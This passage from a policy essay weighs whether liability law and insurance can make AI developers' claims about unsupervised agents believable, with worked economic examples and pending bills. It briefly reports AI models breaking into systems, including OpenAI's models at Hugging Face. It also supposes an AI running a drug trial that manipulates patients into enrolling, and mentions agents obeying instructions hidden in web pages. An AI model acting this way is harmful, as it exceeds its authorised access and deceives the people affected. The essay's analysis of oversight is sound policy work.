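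Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a possible future offer gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

These programmes are too new to have much of a track record. The best sign so far is that Anthropic found its models' fourth break-in while preparing material for METR, but that discovery led the company to correct a disclosure, not to stop a launch. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions. A developer could give the findings that influence by promising to keep an approval step until any objection from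 an evaluator to removing it is resolved. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have promised this.

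## Whether liability can make a developer's assurance believable

An AI developer that tells customers its agent no longer needs supervision usually loses little if that claim is wrong. Holding the developer liable when the agent fails could make its assurance more believable, but only if the developer expects to have to pay and can afford to.

### When a seller's word carries information

A developer's declaration that a system is safe is weak evidence if the developer would say the same of an unsafe system. If a customer is 70% confident that a system is safe, and the developer declares all safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones safe, the declaration raises the customer's confidence only to 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80), or 74%. If the developer declares only 10% of unsafe systems safe, the customer's confidence rises to 96%.

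Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want similar things, but gets vaguer as their interests diverge. For example, an AI agent might deserve any level of freedom from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely and only the developer knowing the right one. The customer wants to grant exactly that level, while the developer always wants 10 points more.

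If the customer believed exact figures, the developer would overstate each one by 10. The most it can credibly say is whether the right level is above or below 30, and the customer then grants the midpoint of that range, 65 or 15. A developer whose agent deserves exactly 30 would like 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so no developer gains by naming the wrong range. If the developer wanted 25 points more than the customer, nothing it said would help the customer.

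A developer can do better by showing evidence that outsiders can check. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that customers' suspicion of silence should then lead sellers to disclose nearly everything. Suppose ten developers have agents that make 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 serious errors per 1,000 tasks. If all ten stay silent, customers assume that each agent makes the average number of errors, 5.5. The five developers with fewer errors gain by publishing their numbers. Customers then assume that the other five average 8, so the developers with 6 and 7 errors publish too. This continues until only the developer with 10 errors is silent.

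The argument assumes that customers know the developer has the figure and has no other reason to withhold it. AI developers often have another reason. When Anthropic redacted METR's most informative evidence, it said that publishing the evidence could help other developers speed up. If that is true, readers can't treat the redaction as a sign of bad news.

Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets suggests a third way for a developer to be believed, by promising to pay for its agent's failures. An employer can learn something from a degree that taught nothing useful, if less able people find it harder to get one. Similarly, a promise to pay for failures costs the maker of a bad agent more than the maker of a good one. Spending $5 million on a launch event proves little, because either could spend the same.

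### A promise to pay

Suppose that a good system has a 1% chance of a serious failure and a bad one has a 10% chance. Loosening human oversight earns the developer $5 million, and a failure costs $100 million. If customers bear that cost, both developers gain $5 million by loosening. If each developer promises to pay, their positions differ:

| | Good system | Bad system |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from loosening | $5 million | $5 million |
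| Expected payment for failures | $1 million | $10 million |
| Result of making the promise | Gains $4 million | Loses $5 million |

Only the developer of a good system gains by promising to accept liability for its failures, so a customer who receives that promise can infer that the system is good without seeing any test results.

The promised payment has to be large and enforceable. If it were less than $50 million, the maker of the bad system would also gain by promising it, and customers could no longer tell the two developers apart. If customers could prove only one failure in four, the maker of the bad system would expect to pay $2.5 million and would still make the promise.

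The promise also fails to screen out developers that are honestly mistaken, and this weakness matters more here because conflicts of interest often lead to honest mistakes. The promise deters a developer that knows its system is bad, but one that sincerely puts a 10% risk at 1% will make the same promise as the maker of a good system. The possible $5 million loss gives that developer a reason to check its estimate. But in the experiments on biased judgement, people favoured their own side even though they were paid a little for being accurate, and nobody knows how far larger sums would reduce the bias.

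A legal promise may be unnecessary if customers can punish a dishonest seller by leaving. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that this works only if the seller would lose more income from losing customers' trust than it would gain by cheating. Suppose a developer can make a one-time gain of $5 million by passing an unsafe agent, while its reputation brings in an extra $1 million a year. At an interest rate of 10%, that income is worth $10 million today if it lasts forever, so honesty is more profitable if the chance of exposure is above 50%. If the developer expects the market to change so much that the extra income stops after three years, its reputation is worth only about $2.5 million, and dishonesty is more profitable even if exposure is certain. A company that thinks a race for dominance will end soon is close to this position.

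### What developers owe under current law

Courts can make developers pay for harm they would not volunteer to cover, and the Trump administration is counting on courts to do so. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. But few precedents show whether the company that built an AI agent or the one that used it must pay for the harm it does, or how careful a developer has to be.

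A victim's clearest route is to sue for negligence. According to Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?*, the victim must prove that the developer skipped a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, not whether the journey was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, a court might ask whether a developer ran the usual tests before it dropped an approval step, but not whether dropping the step was worth the risk. A developer that followed weak industry habits could well escape liability, although American courts can find that a whole industry has been careless.

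Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for a defective design or a missing warning, but it is unsettled how far AI systems count as products. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would classify them as products, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). Even if they were classified this way, product liability may leave a gap. It traditionally covers injuries and property damage much more readily than purely financial losses, which are the main harm an agent that pays invoices is likely to cause.

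Developers' standard business terms also commonly limit what a customer can recover to about a year's fees. Suppose a customer pays $20 million a year, $5 million of which comes from looser oversight. Under that limit, the maker of the bad system in the example faces an expected payment of at most $2 million, which is less than the $5 million it gains. It therefore profits from looser oversight regardless of what it knows about the risk, and the customer learns nothing from its willingness to sign the contract.

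Developers have decent reasons to cap their liability. They don't know whether a customer will use the agent to sort recipes or run a payroll, and the customer can take its own precautions. But developers do make exceptions. In November 2023, OpenAI promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over its models' output and to pay the resulting costs. A developer could similarly offer a much higher cap for losses from any action that it says no longer needs a person's approval. For everyday mistakes, which the developer could easily afford to pay for, customers might learn more from such an offer than from another test score.

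A contractual cap on liability binds only the customer who signed the contract, so a third party harmed by an AI agent can still sue the developer. The developer may try to pass that cost on by requiring the customer to reimburse it. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* also has a section on unconscionable limits on liability.

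### Certificates that protect against lawsuits

Legislators have struggled to pass liability laws for AI developers. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that included such liability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the state bills that followed concentrated on transparency. Some proposals would even protect developers from lawsuits in return for good behaviour.

California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have protected a developer from liability if it met the standards of a private body accredited by the state. Connecticut has enacted a milder pilot version that lets the state approve up to five certifiers. The Institute for Law & AI explains that a Connecticut certificate would help a company in court but not shield it entirely.

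A complete shield removes the liability that made the developer's assurance informative, so the customer has to rely on the certifier instead. If a lenient certifier would pass 60% of bad systems, the developer of a bad system can expect to gain $3 million by applying, and will apply unless the process costs more than that. Connecticut's design is better in this respect because a certified developer still faces some liability.

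Ball favours shielding developers from liability, but only for harm from customers' misuse of a model. The principle is sensible, since nobody expects a phone company to pay for fraud committed over its lines. Developers could still be held liable when an agent does something that neither they nor the customer wanted, which is the main worry when human oversight declines. Courts would have trouble with cases in between, such as an agent that follows malicious instructions a stranger has hidden in a web page.

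OpenAI has supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield developers from liability for much larger harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The bill would protect a developer that had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The developer would describe in its own framework how it judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. A company could therefore publish an honest but badly biased assessment and not be liable for a disaster that followed. OpenAI later rejected a blanket shield in its blueprint for federal law, though the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the blueprint states liability only as a principle.

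Several bills in Congress, none of which has become law, would increase developers' liability. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, a regime that Hashim and colleagues call ambitious. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would hold both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with civil and criminal penalties (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

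### Harm too large to pay for

Even the strictest of these bills can't make a company pay money it doesn't have. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgement-proof problem. People or companies that can't pay for the harm they might cause are judgement-proof, and the threat of having to pay doesn't fully deter them.

Suppose a release is worth $2 billion to its developer and has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the release is bad for society unless other people gain a lot from it. But a developer with $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $1 billion, which leaves it with an expected net gain of $1 billion.

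The developer will also spend too little on safeguards. A safeguard that cost $1 billion and halved the risk would spare society $2.5 billion in expected harm but save the developer only $0.5 billion. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. It would take 160 companies worth $100 billion each to pay for a disaster that large. Even the $100 billion figure may be optimistic, because much of an AI company's value comes from the future sales investors expect, which a catastrophe would probably wipe out.

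A developer could cover the damages if its agent paid the wrong supplier, but a catastrophe might bankrupt it before it had paid in full. Liability can therefore add much more credibility to a developer's assurances about office work than to the conclusions about catastrophic risk in its safety framework.

### Strict liability and near misses

Weil wants courts to go further and apply strict liability to the development of frontier AI. Under strict liability, someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a tiger has to pay for the resulting injuries however careful they were. Nobody yet knows which precautions are sufficient, so a developer could follow every best practice and still release something dangerous. The developer also knows more about its system than any regulator does, and strict liability gives it a reason to act on that knowledge, including any private doubts that don't appear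 in its risk reports. The Future of Life Institute has drafted a model state bill that applies strict liability to catastrophic harm, so that victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect.

Strict liability doesn't address harm a company can't pay for, so Weil proposes adding punitive damages for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer severe side effects. Ordinary damages would compensate those patients. Weil would have the court add a sum for the far worse outcome the developer risked by releasing a system that deceives people to finish its task.

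In the $500 billion example, the developer ignores $4 billion of the expected harm, which is 1% of the $400 billion it couldn't pay. How much a court would have to add for each near miss depends on how common near misses are:

| Near misses for every disaster | Extra damages for each near miss | Could a company with $100 billion pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.4 billion | Yes |
| 100 | $4 billion | Yes |
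| 10 | $40 billion | Yes, but only twice |
| 2 | $200 billion | No |

If there were ten near misses for every disaster on the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, the extra damages would be about $1.6 trillion per near miss. Weil accepts that the method fails if near misses are rare. In that case, he would consider requiring approval before release, as the FDA does for medicines.

Courts would struggle with the method even where warnings are common, since they would have to estimate the probability and cost of harm that didn't happen. The Constitution is another obstacle in the United States. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that it would rarely accept punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation, and a near miss may cause little harm to compensate.

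The proposal could also discourage candour. If each of the break-ins that Anthropic found in its records had exposed it to billions of dollars in damages, its lawyers might have advised it not to search those records. Courts could reduce the damages for companies that report promptly, but the reduction would have to be very large to make reporting worthwhile when the victim is unlikely to find out.

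### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes addressing the judgement-proof problem by making the other frontier developers pay whatever the developer responsible for the harm can't. Each would pay in proportion to its own riskiness, which regulators might estimate from its computing power and AI revenue. State funds that cover the customers of failed insurers work similarly.

Suppose five developers have $100 billion each, just enough together to pay for the $500 billion disaster. The developer planning the release would still expect to gain $1 billion, because its own maximum loss hasn't changed. But each of its four rivals would now face an expected cost of $1 billion, so together they would expect to lose $4 billion if the release went ahead. Engineers at a competing company are among the people best placed to judge a developer's claims, and under this scheme their company would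 lose money if they were too trusting.

Rival developers would also need some way to act on their doubts about each other's systems. Friedman suggests joint agreements and shared safety technology, but competitors that agree to delay each other's products may break antitrust law. A rival also has commercial reasons to call a good system unsafe, so it would have a conflict of interest too. And a formula that sets each company's share of liability by computing power and revenue measures its size more than its care. Two equally large developers would owe the same share for a disaster caused by a third company, even if one kept an approval step and the other dropped it.

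### Proof, delay and innovation

Every version of liability requires someone to show what caused the harm. An agent's action may result from the developer's training, the customer's instructions and an attacker's trick, and the records that could show how much each contributed usually belong to the companies the victim is suing. The Future of Life Institute proposes making the developer and the customer jointly liable, so that the victim can collect first and the two companies can argue about their shares afterwards. Joint liability doesn't help people who never learn that an agent leaked their data. Weil also concedes that liability can't deal with harm spread thinly across society, such as election interference.

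Damages also come late, because a serious lawsuit can take years, while a developer may update its model almost every week. If a company discounts future money at 15% a year, paying $100 million in five years is equivalent to paying about $50 million today. At that level, the maker of the bad system in the earlier example would break even, so the promise to pay would no longer deter it. A regulator that can withdraw a permit, as California did with Cruise, acts much faster.

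The main economic objection to liability is that it would slow useful AI. Reason argues that the AI LEAD Act and a companion bill would set back American AI and the economy. Weil replies that a developer would hold back only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits, which is when society should want it to. This is right if the developer collects most of the benefits. But suppose a release earns the developer $2 billion, is worth another $6 billion to customers and the public, and causes $5 billion of expected harm. Society would gain $3 billion, yet a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $3 billion and cancel the release. It could recover part of the difference by charging customers more, but it can't charge everyone who benefits.

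Developers might also move to countries with weaker laws. They would still be liable for harm they caused elsewhere, but Weil acknowledges that victims may struggle to collect from a company with few assets in their country, and suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments.

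## Whether insurance can make a developer's assurance believable

When a developer promises to pay for its agent's failures, customers have more reason to believe that the agent is safe. But a developer that sincerely overestimates its agent's safety will make the same promise, and no developer can pay more than it has. Insurance might help with both problems, because an insurer has to agree with the developer's estimate of the risk and risk its own money on it.

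### How an insurer backs its estimate with money

In the earlier liability example, a good system had a 1% chance of a failure costing $100 million, a bad one had a 10% chance, and loosening human oversight earned either developer $5 million. Suppose the law now requires developers to insure against the full loss. An insurer that can tell the systems apart will charge slightly more than it expects to pay out, say $1.2 million for the good system and $12 million for the bad one. At that price, the maker of the bad system will not loosen oversight, even if it believes its system is good.

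If the insurer mistakenly charges $1.2 million to cover the bad system, it can expect to lose $8.8 million. An auditor who misjudges the same system keeps the fee and perhaps the client. By some estimates, more than 500 firms in Britain offer to test or certify AI systems. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that such firms don't stand to lose money in proportion to the risks they assess.

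The insurer also gains by making the system safer. It can require safeguards, check that the developer keeps them running, and refuse claims from a developer that breaks the terms. If a $1 million monitoring system cut the bad system's risk from 10% to 2%, the premium would fall to $2.4 million, and the developer could then loosen oversight at a profit.

Insurers have reasons to be lenient too, since they earn nothing from customers they turn away. If five insurers offer quotes, the developer will tend to choose the one that underestimates the risk most. That insurer may not discover its mistake for years. Even if the risk of failure is 10% a year, there is a 73% chance of no failure in the first three years, and the manager who sold the policy may have changed jobs by then.

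### Compulsory insurance or licensed verifiers

The Institute for Law & AI proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to private verifiers that developers choose and pay. Developers would presumably still choose their insurer, but a lenient insurer would have to pay for the failures it overlooked. Insurance would need to be compulsory because a developer could otherwise go uninsured if the quote was high, and a company that couldn't pay for a disaster anyway has little reason to insure against one.

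In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues against requiring many developers to carry limited cover. Trout would instead require a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters, so it would want them to be careful. But the owners would all earn more from agents that need less supervision, so they might also agree on lax standards.

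CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends licensing independent verifiers, on the grounds that insurers can't price risks they can't see. Fathom, which promotes such verifiers, sponsored the paper. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents, though Trout finished the research before joining and AIUC did not fund it. Both proposals therefore have advocates who could benefit from their adoption.

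The two ideas can also work together if the insurer hires the verifier, because the insurer loses money when the report is too generous. That would remove much of the problem with letting developers choose their own verifiers.

### Fire insurance

Insurers have sometimes made new technology safer. They founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with fires caused by electrical equipment, and came to use its mark of approval to decide whether to insure a product. Two years later, fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association, which still writes model safety codes. The codes have no legal force until a government adopts them, but insurers encourage adoption by charging less where communities enforce them well.

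Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, explains why an insurer may care more about fire safety than a homeowner does. A fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours, which benefits an insurer covering most of the street but not the homeowner. Likewise, an insurer covering thousands of businesses that use the same AI model would benefit from getting a fault in the model fixed.

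This history shows that insurers wrote useful rules and got people to follow them, but not how many fires this prevented, because builders and fire brigades also improved over the same period. In 2012, the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue collected examples favourable to insurers. In 2022, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz responded with cases in which insurers charged too little to win business, or helped customers avoid liability by hiding information.

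### Nuclear power and the limit on liability

In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover the full cost of a nuclear accident, and utilities would not build reactors without cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required the operators of large reactors to buy as much private insurance as they could get. The act also committed the government to pay a further amount and capped the operators' total liability. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a charge that every operator must pay after a serious accident at any reactor. The total available is now roughly $16 billion.

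The shared charge gives operators a reason to watch one another, but the cap weakens their incentive to prevent the worst accidents, because an operator saves nothing by preventing damage beyond the limit. Nobody knows how much the cap reduced what operators had at stake. In 1990, the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated that the cap was worth about $22 million a year per reactor, but when Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes redid the calculation in 1998, they got about $2.3 million.

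The government also set its own fees badly. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that the government charged a fixed amount per unit of a plant's maximum power output. A careful operator therefore paid as much as a careless one with a plant of the same size.

Private insurers judged the risk of a serious reactor incident better than a government report did. In the 1970s, the insurers expected one about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, while the report estimated once in 20,000. Trout says the insurers' figure was the right order of magnitude, although there have been few serious accidents to test it against.

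After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Their mutual insurer gave discounts for good results, and serious incidents became much rarer. Federal regulators also tightened their rules after the accident, so insurance can't explain all of the improvement. Nuclear insurers also had an easier job than AI insurers would. CSIS notes that the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under a single regulator, while businesses use AI models in millions of different ways.

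### Why cyber insurance is a warning

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and similar failures, became a large business without doing much to make customers more secure. According to CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study that insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover rather than security. Insurers set shallow security requirements and often didn't enforce them. They also routinely reimbursed customers for ransom payments, which may have helped finance more attacks.

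Trout adds that insurers sometimes brought in lawyers who kept investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. That could reduce what the insurer had to pay while leaving the customer just as vulnerable to the next attack. Trout thinks the market has improved recently, because insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require protections such as a second proof of identity at login.

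Cyber insurers made money even while they knew little about how careful each policyholder was, because they could predict total claims well enough from policyholders' size and industry. But if an insurer charges every company of a certain size $3 million, outsiders can't use the price to tell which of those companies is safer. Trout replies that even crude premiums discourage companies from taking on too much risky activity. That is useful, but it doesn't help a developer's customer decide whether to believe that developer.

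### What insurers will cover in 2026

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risk. According to CSIS, The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurance groups have filed for such exclusions this year. Most use standard wording that excludes injuries and property damage arising from generative AI, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). The insurer W.R. Berkley went further, proposing to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover because of an accusation.

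Insurers with permission to exclude AI don't necessarily do so. AIG, for example, obtained permission but said it had no current plans to use it. For now, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in "silent" cover, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues. This means older policies that neither include nor exclude agents, and whose premiums don't reflect the risk. The wording of a policy can also leave it unclear whether a failure is covered. Most cyber policies assume a human attacker, so Hugging Face's policy may or may not cover the break-in by OpenAI's models, according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*.

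Even willing insurers offer developers little cover compared with the possible losses. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that from its own funds to settle one copyright case.

The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied nine standard tests of insurability to generative AI in October 2025. According to CSIS, generative AI failed three of them outright. For example, the largest possible loss was too big, and customers knew far more than insurers about their own use of AI.

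The largest loss is a problem because one fault can affect many customers at once, and three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect to pay about $100 million and will almost never pay more than $130 million. If the losses all depend on one fault in a shared model, the insurer will usually pay nothing, but one year in a hundred it will owe $10 billion. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital.

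Trout, Koyejo and colleagues therefore recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures at these suppliers for now. This would protect insurers, but it would also exclude many of the failures that a developer's assurance is about. If a flaw in Claude made a customer's agent unsafe to run without approvals, the customer's policy wouldn't pay for the damage and its premium wouldn't reflect the risk.

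The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect the shortage of cover to be temporary. They argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI are exaggerated, since existing policies already pay some claims and a separate market will develop, as one did for cyberattacks.

### The specialist insurers

A few companies already sell insurance made for AI. Munich Re agrees an acceptable error rate with the customer and pays if the system does worse. Armilla covers up to $25 million for risks that include false or inaccurate output. AIUC covers up to $50 million and requires customers to meet AIUC-1, its own safety standard for agents, with outside tests every quarter.

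AIUC has close ties to the companies whose models its customers use. According to Fortune (2025), its chief executive was an early Anthropic employee, and another member of the founding team was chief operating officer of METR. AgentInsured, a website about insurance for AI agents, lists Anthropic's Ben Mann among AIUC's investors. AIUC also led *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose co-authors include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. These people know the technology well, but it would be awkward for them to declare Anthropic's models too risky to insure.

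Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that AIUC both certifies agents and insures them. This is less worrying if AIUC loses money when a certified agent fails. But the company that assesses a customer isn't always the one that pays the claims. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup* describes a managing general agent, a business that sells insurance and finds someone else to pay the claims. Armilla works this way. A business that earns its money from sales has some of an auditor's incentive to approve customers, although it will struggle to find backers if its policies lose too much money.

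### Moral hazard and missing information

Insurance can also make a developer less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Suppose a $50,000 safeguard would halve a 2% chance of a $10 million loss, reducing the expected loss by $100,000. An uninsured developer would buy the safeguard, but a fully insured one would not unless the insurer lowered the premium in return. Even a developer that had to pay 20% of any loss would save only $20,000 on average by buying it.

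Trout accepts the problem but argues that insurance can still reduce harm if developers were already taking too little care. A developer that couldn't pay for a disaster already ignores most of the cost, so being insured makes it less careful by a smaller amount. An insurer with larger reserves has more reason to prevent the disaster. This argument works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is in place.

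Insurers have difficulty assessing the risk of AI agents. A cyber insurer can scan a customer's systems from outside, but Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* points out that such a scan doesn't show what an agent has the authority to do or which actions need a person's approval. Customers are reluctant to share internal data that an insurer could later use to refuse a claim. Insurers may also prefer not to look, because they could be sued if they found a weakness and did nothing about it.

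Insurers could refuse to cover developers that don't let them test their systems, and a developer legally required to have insurance would find it hard to deny them access. They could also cancel the policy of a developer that lied to them. But some proposed remedies would leave insurers dependent on the developer. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues suggest that insurers work with the companies that supply the models to monitor how customers use them. An insurer covering an agent built on Claude would then rely partly on Anthropic's records.

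Past claims are another weak source of information. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months, or eightfold in a year, so insurers may learn little about this year's agents from last year's claims. Trout answers that insurers can attack an AI system to see how it fails, which nobody can do cheaply with a nuclear plant. Such testing is less useful for rare faults that testers haven't thought of.

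Insurers could also learn faster by pooling their data. In the United States, insurers and anaesthetists studied malpractice claims together and used them to write safer procedures. Doctors who adopted these procedures paid 15–25% less for insurance. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better equipment also helped. AI insurers have less reason to cooperate at this stage, because whoever has the best data can win the most profitable customers.

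### Captives and uninsurable disasters

A developer can avoid an outsider's judgement by insuring itself through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. CSIS says OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly both explored this. A captive may set money aside for victims, but outsiders learn nothing from its premium, because the developer is paying itself. If the law required insurance and allowed captives, the richest developers could comply without convincing anyone that their systems were safe. This is why Trout would ban captives that insure only their parent.

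Very large disasters are harder to deal with. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues expect private insurers to provide almost no cover for those costing more than $50 billion. Insurers could still cover the first part of the loss, but the premium for such a policy would be misleading. The table compares two invented agents, each with a $50 million policy:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a failure in a year | 1% | 1% |
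| Harm if it fails | $50 million | $50 billion |
| Average cost to the insurer | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Average harm to society | $0.5 million | $500 million |

The insurer would charge the same for both, although Agent B is a thousand times more dangerous.

Governments could provide the missing cover. CSIS favours a version of the nuclear scheme in which private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, the AI industry the next tens of billions, and the government anything beyond that. Developers would have more at stake than they do now, but like reactor operators, they would have less reason to worry about losses the government covers.

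Trout would address this by charging developers a government fee for each large training run, based on its estimated risk. The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, who would earn bonuses for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted, a method meant to reward honesty. Developers would take part, but their answers wouldn't affect their own fees. They could still exaggerate the danger of rivals' models, so Trout would make sure that independent experts greatly outnumbered developers. This fee would be better than one based only on the size of the training run. However, the experts would lose nothing if they underestimated a disaster, so the fee would be a less credible measure of risk than an insurer's price.

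With catastrophe bonds, investors would stake money on an estimate of the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that investors would provide money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer. If a defined catastrophe happened, the investors' money would go towards the losses. If investors demanded higher payments for one developer's bond than for another's, outsiders would learn something about how investors see the risk. But investors know little about AI disasters, and a single price for a whole company would hardly change if the company dropped one approval step.

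### When a premium is informative

Insurance premiums would be most informative about loosening human oversight if the insurer quoted one price with the approval step and another without it. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 tasks a year. As in the earlier example, each check costs $5, one task in a hundred contains a $2,000 error, and the reviewer catches half of the errors. An insurer that adds 20% to its expected payments would charge $1.2 million with the checks and $2.4 million without them. The checks cost $500,000 and reduce the premium by $1.2 million, so the customer should keep them. If the insurer believed the error rate was 0.4%, dropping the checks would add only $480,000 to the premium, and the customer could reasonably drop them.

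The difference between the quotes is therefore an outsider's estimate of what human approval is worth. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test, under which automation is acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. But the quotes reflect only the losses the policy covers. If most of the harm falls on people who can't recover their losses, the customer may still drop checks that are worth keeping.

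This method suits agents that pay invoices, issue refunds or make bookings, because customers notice most of the mistakes and can work out what they cost. A policy like Munich Re's would be especially useful here. An insurer might promise to pay if an agent's error rate exceeded the 0.4% its developer claimed. If the true rate were 1%, the agent would make about 100 errors in its first 10,000 tasks, rather than the 40 the insurer expected. The insurer would find out quickly, and so would anyone who could see its prices. Insurers would have to publish their prices, limits and exclusions, because a low premium may only mean that the policy covers little.

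A premium provides much less evidence about the risk from an agent that could leak documents or leave security holes in a program, since victims who never discover the harm don't make claims. It provides almost no evidence about the risk of a developer letting its own research agents work unsupervised, because the developer can do that without buying a separate policy, and the worst outcomes would cost far more than any insurer could pay. Even if an insurer refused to cover such agents, outsiders couldn't tell whether it thought they were dangerous or didn't know how to price them.
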